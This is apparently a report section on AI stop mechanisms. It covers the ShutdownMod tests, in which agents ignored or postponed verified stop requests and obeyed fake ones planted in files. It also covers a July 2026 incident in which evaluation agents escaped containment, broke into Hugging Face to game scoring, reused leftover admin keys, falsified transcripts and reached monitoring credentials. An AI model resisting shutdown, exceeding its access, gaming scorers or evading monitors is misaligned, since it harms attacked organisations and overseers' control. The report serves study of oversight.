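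### Stop requests that an agent can verify

The newest shutdown test, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), uses brief requests of that kind. It inserted a request to stop into recordings of AI agents at work and observed what the model did next. Elliott Thornley, who proposed training agents to have no preference about when they stop, is a co-author.

An agent might reasonably ignore a stop request that looks like a trick, so the team let the agents check a digital signature showing whether the request came from their operator. An agent could then stop, ask to postpone, refuse or keep working. The test covered seven models, 150 tasks, six wordings and ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 trials. The tasks came from two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between software developers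 and coding agents.

Models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench.

The team also ran a smaller version without signatures, and another in which it hid fake stop requests in files that the agents read while working. The agents were supposed to ignore these requests. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench.

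| Model | Ignored or put off a real request, signature available | Same, no signature | Obeyed a fake request (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Without signatures, most models that reliably obeyed real requests also obeyed many fake ones. Anyone who could get text into Gemini 3.1 Pro's context could probably stop it. Fable 5 rarely obeyed fake requests but ignored nearly a quarter of the unsigned real ones. With signatures available, it obeyed all the real requests, which suggests that doubt about the sender explained most of its earlier failures. The fake requests used only one of the six wordings, and there were only 32 trials per model.

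Signing shutdown requests did not prevent every failure. On SWE-chat, 61% of the failures came after the agent had verified that the request was genuine. In a similar case on another task set, Kimi K3 verified a shutdown request and then postponed shutting down because it had not yet submitted its finished work. When a message warned Kimi that it had nearly used up its computing budget and ordered it to stop, it treated the warning as a reason to hurry.

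On SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, most agents that failed to stop issued their next command. Explicit refusals or requests for delay made up 17% of the failures on SWE-bench and 29% on Terminal-Bench, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would miss most failures. An operator needs to check that activity has ended, whatever the agent replies.

The experiment did not test whether agents would try to prevent a request to stop. As Biyani and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would get a perfect score. The agents were also pursuing goals that the test had given them, so the results may not carry over to a system that acquired bad goals in training. And because the team blocked the agents' commands, the test could not show whether an agent that agreed to stop would have done so.

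### Whether models recognise a test

Models sometimes raise the possibility that a shutdown is a test. The Google DeepMind team used a model to classify Gemini's written reasoning after the shutdown message. In 33% of the runs that failed to comply, Gemini considered whether the message was part of the challenge. In the version with advance warning, fewer runs failed to comply, and the figure was 89%. The team does not give the share for runs that complied, so these numbers cannot show whether suspicion caused the failures.

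A model that suspects it is being tested could behave better or worse than it would in service. The hypothetical agent in the previous section behaved better when it recognised a test, but a model that treats the shutdown as a puzzle may resist it in the test and comply in service.

Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to estimate the probability that each of their test transcripts came from an evaluation. With the stop request included, the estimates averaged 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench. The replayed SWE-chat sessions averaged 0.43 before the request and 0.79 after it. Transcripts of ordinary use averaged 0.81, so the judges could hardly tell the replayed sessions from real work. However, the models under test were newer than the judges and may be better at recognising tests.

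Resistance was not consistently higher in realistic tests. Qwen and Kimi failed more often on SWE-chat than on SWE-bench, while DeepSeek failed less often. Scoring differed between the task sets, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of recognition.

A safety case that relies on shutdown tests also needs evidence that the results hold in real use. Operators could collect some of this evidence by stopping agents at random during ordinary work, which would also serve as a proof test of the stop mechanism.

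Investigators also need records they can trust. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined transcripts from the July incident described below and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them, all on a small scale. In their written reasoning, the agents aimed to fool an automated scorer, never a human reader. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may concern different logs, but the disagreement is reason enough to store records where agents cannot reach them.

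### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI had turned off its usual safety filters to measure the models' full abilities, so containment depended on the test environment. Each agent worked in its own closed-off software container, without direct internet access, and got the software it needed from an internal package service.

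All the containers depended on that service. Agents used it to leave messages for one another and then, through flaws unknown at the time, to reach the internet. In fail-safe terms, it was a common cause of failure, because compromising it defeated both the barrier between the agents and the barrier around them. Wijk and colleagues, two of them from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

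No part of the agents had broken when they attacked Hugging Face. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI explains that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and that some of those 198 may be impossible. They made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents were looking for another way to get a passing score, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

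The table follows the dates in OpenAI's report.

| Date in 2026 | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training runs reach the internet, and around then an internal team sees forbidden access | The report describes no shutdown |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about activity that responders trace to ExploitGym | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
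| 4–5 July | The package service crashes, and responders find that someone has taken administrator control | OpenAI takes it offline, rebuilds it and resumes testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | None |
| 19 July | An alert reveals agents attacking OpenAI's own systems | Staff begin stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |
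| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face | It blocks the evaluation and informs Hugging Face |

OpenAI's monitoring never detected the attack on Hugging Face. An alert about something else led to the discovery of the attack, nearly eight days after agents first ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers and six days after it ended. The agents had taken less than 13 hours to get from a single machine to administrator control of several clusters.

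The alert of 27 June was the best chance to prevent the breach. Detection worked, a person received the alarm, and that person's colleagues traced it to the right evaluation, but the decision about how to respond failed. An earlier stop might also have led someone to examine the message board, whose significance the leaders of incident response did not recognize even after the crash in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed signals.

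Stopping the runs did not immediately make the system safe either. Agents from a different model had by then used keys left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access. OpenAI reported that all workloads of the main model's family were shut down by 23 July, but it found and stopped another version on 29 July. Before a developer can say that a system has stopped, it needs a list of everything that is running and everything agents may have left behind.

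OpenAI's report describes no agent that blocked a shutdown command. The breach shows that a working stop command helps little if nobody uses it. The account of the response is OpenAI's own, though outside advisers such as the security firm CrowdStrike validated key findings. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate OpenAI's response.

### Incidents that took longer to find

In June 2026, agents also accessed an Australian Medicare portal. The access came to light in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September. That was too late for a response to protect anyone from the original event, though it could still prevent a repeat.

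The same was true of several incidents on US government websites that summer, which OpenAI disclosed on 25 September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that agents found access keys for Department of Education data but collected only public information. Other agents copied freely available material from the Securities and Exchange Commission to another site without being asked. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026).

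### Pauses as shutdown and degraded operation

OpenAI's responses look like a fallback chain that people operated by hand. In July, it blocked ExploitGym and cut its research containers off from outside networks while other research continued, which is degraded operation. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the internal model behind most of the attack, and of models derived from it, which shut down one system while the company kept working. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that by 18 August the company had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety.

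In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days. The company said it would restart only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

Training and internal use resumed on 1 October under tighter conditions. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes offline training environments. OpenAI also had teams of agents try to break out of them. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, these agents escaped from containers, moved between systems and reached the live internet before OpenAI fixed the weaknesses. OpenAI says it found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, which leaves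 open the possibility of harder routes.

The decision to restart needs as much scrutiny as the decision to stop. The company that wanted to resume training also judged its own safeguards sufficient. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported several new vulnerabilities from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified this.

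In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Withholding a model protects the public from customers' mistakes and misuse, but it offers less protection against what happened in July, when a model that OpenAI had never intended to release did most of the damage.

### OpenAI's new stopping rules

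OpenAI now runs monitors that check its models' written reasoning and actions during training and testing, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and if the teams cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

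If both targets are met, a pause would come about an hour after the activity surfaces, compared with the 13 hours the agents needed inside Hugging Face. The rule will also stop some harmless runs, which is acceptable because pausing an evaluation endangers nobody, unlike landing a drone in a busy tunnel.

Two further measures were still in development in August. One would let staff halt all evaluations or agents of a given type across the company. The other would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answered the page. Both depend on the monitor raising an alarm. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate after studying the incident in detail.

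### What IEEE 7009 and P7009.1 would have added

OpenAI's technical report does not mention IEEE 7009 or P7009.1. The web searches for adopters of the standard also found no AI developers, but they did not cover each company's safety frameworks and system cards (documents that developers publish about a model's abilities and risks).

The OpenAI agents count as autonomous systems. A fail-safe design for ExploitGym would have had to define a safe state, such as one in which all agents were halted, their access keys were revoked and the package service had been checked for anything they had stored. The rebuild of 5–6 July removed some shared credentials and blocked known flaws, but testing resumed within two days and agents were back on the internet a day later.

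The follow-on project, P7009.1, fits the events of June more closely, because under it responders could have stopped the run as anomalous without first understanding what the agents were doing. A manager reviewing near misses could have compared the forbidden internet access in May with the alert in June. But P7009.1 had no published text for OpenAI to follow, and an internal test may not count as operation under its scope.

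Neither project's public descriptions cover a system that searches for weaknesses in its own containment. OpenAI's report recommends several overlapping, independent controls for each security objective. For these controls to be independent, each must still work after agents have taken over the others. On 19 July, the agents gained access to credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool.
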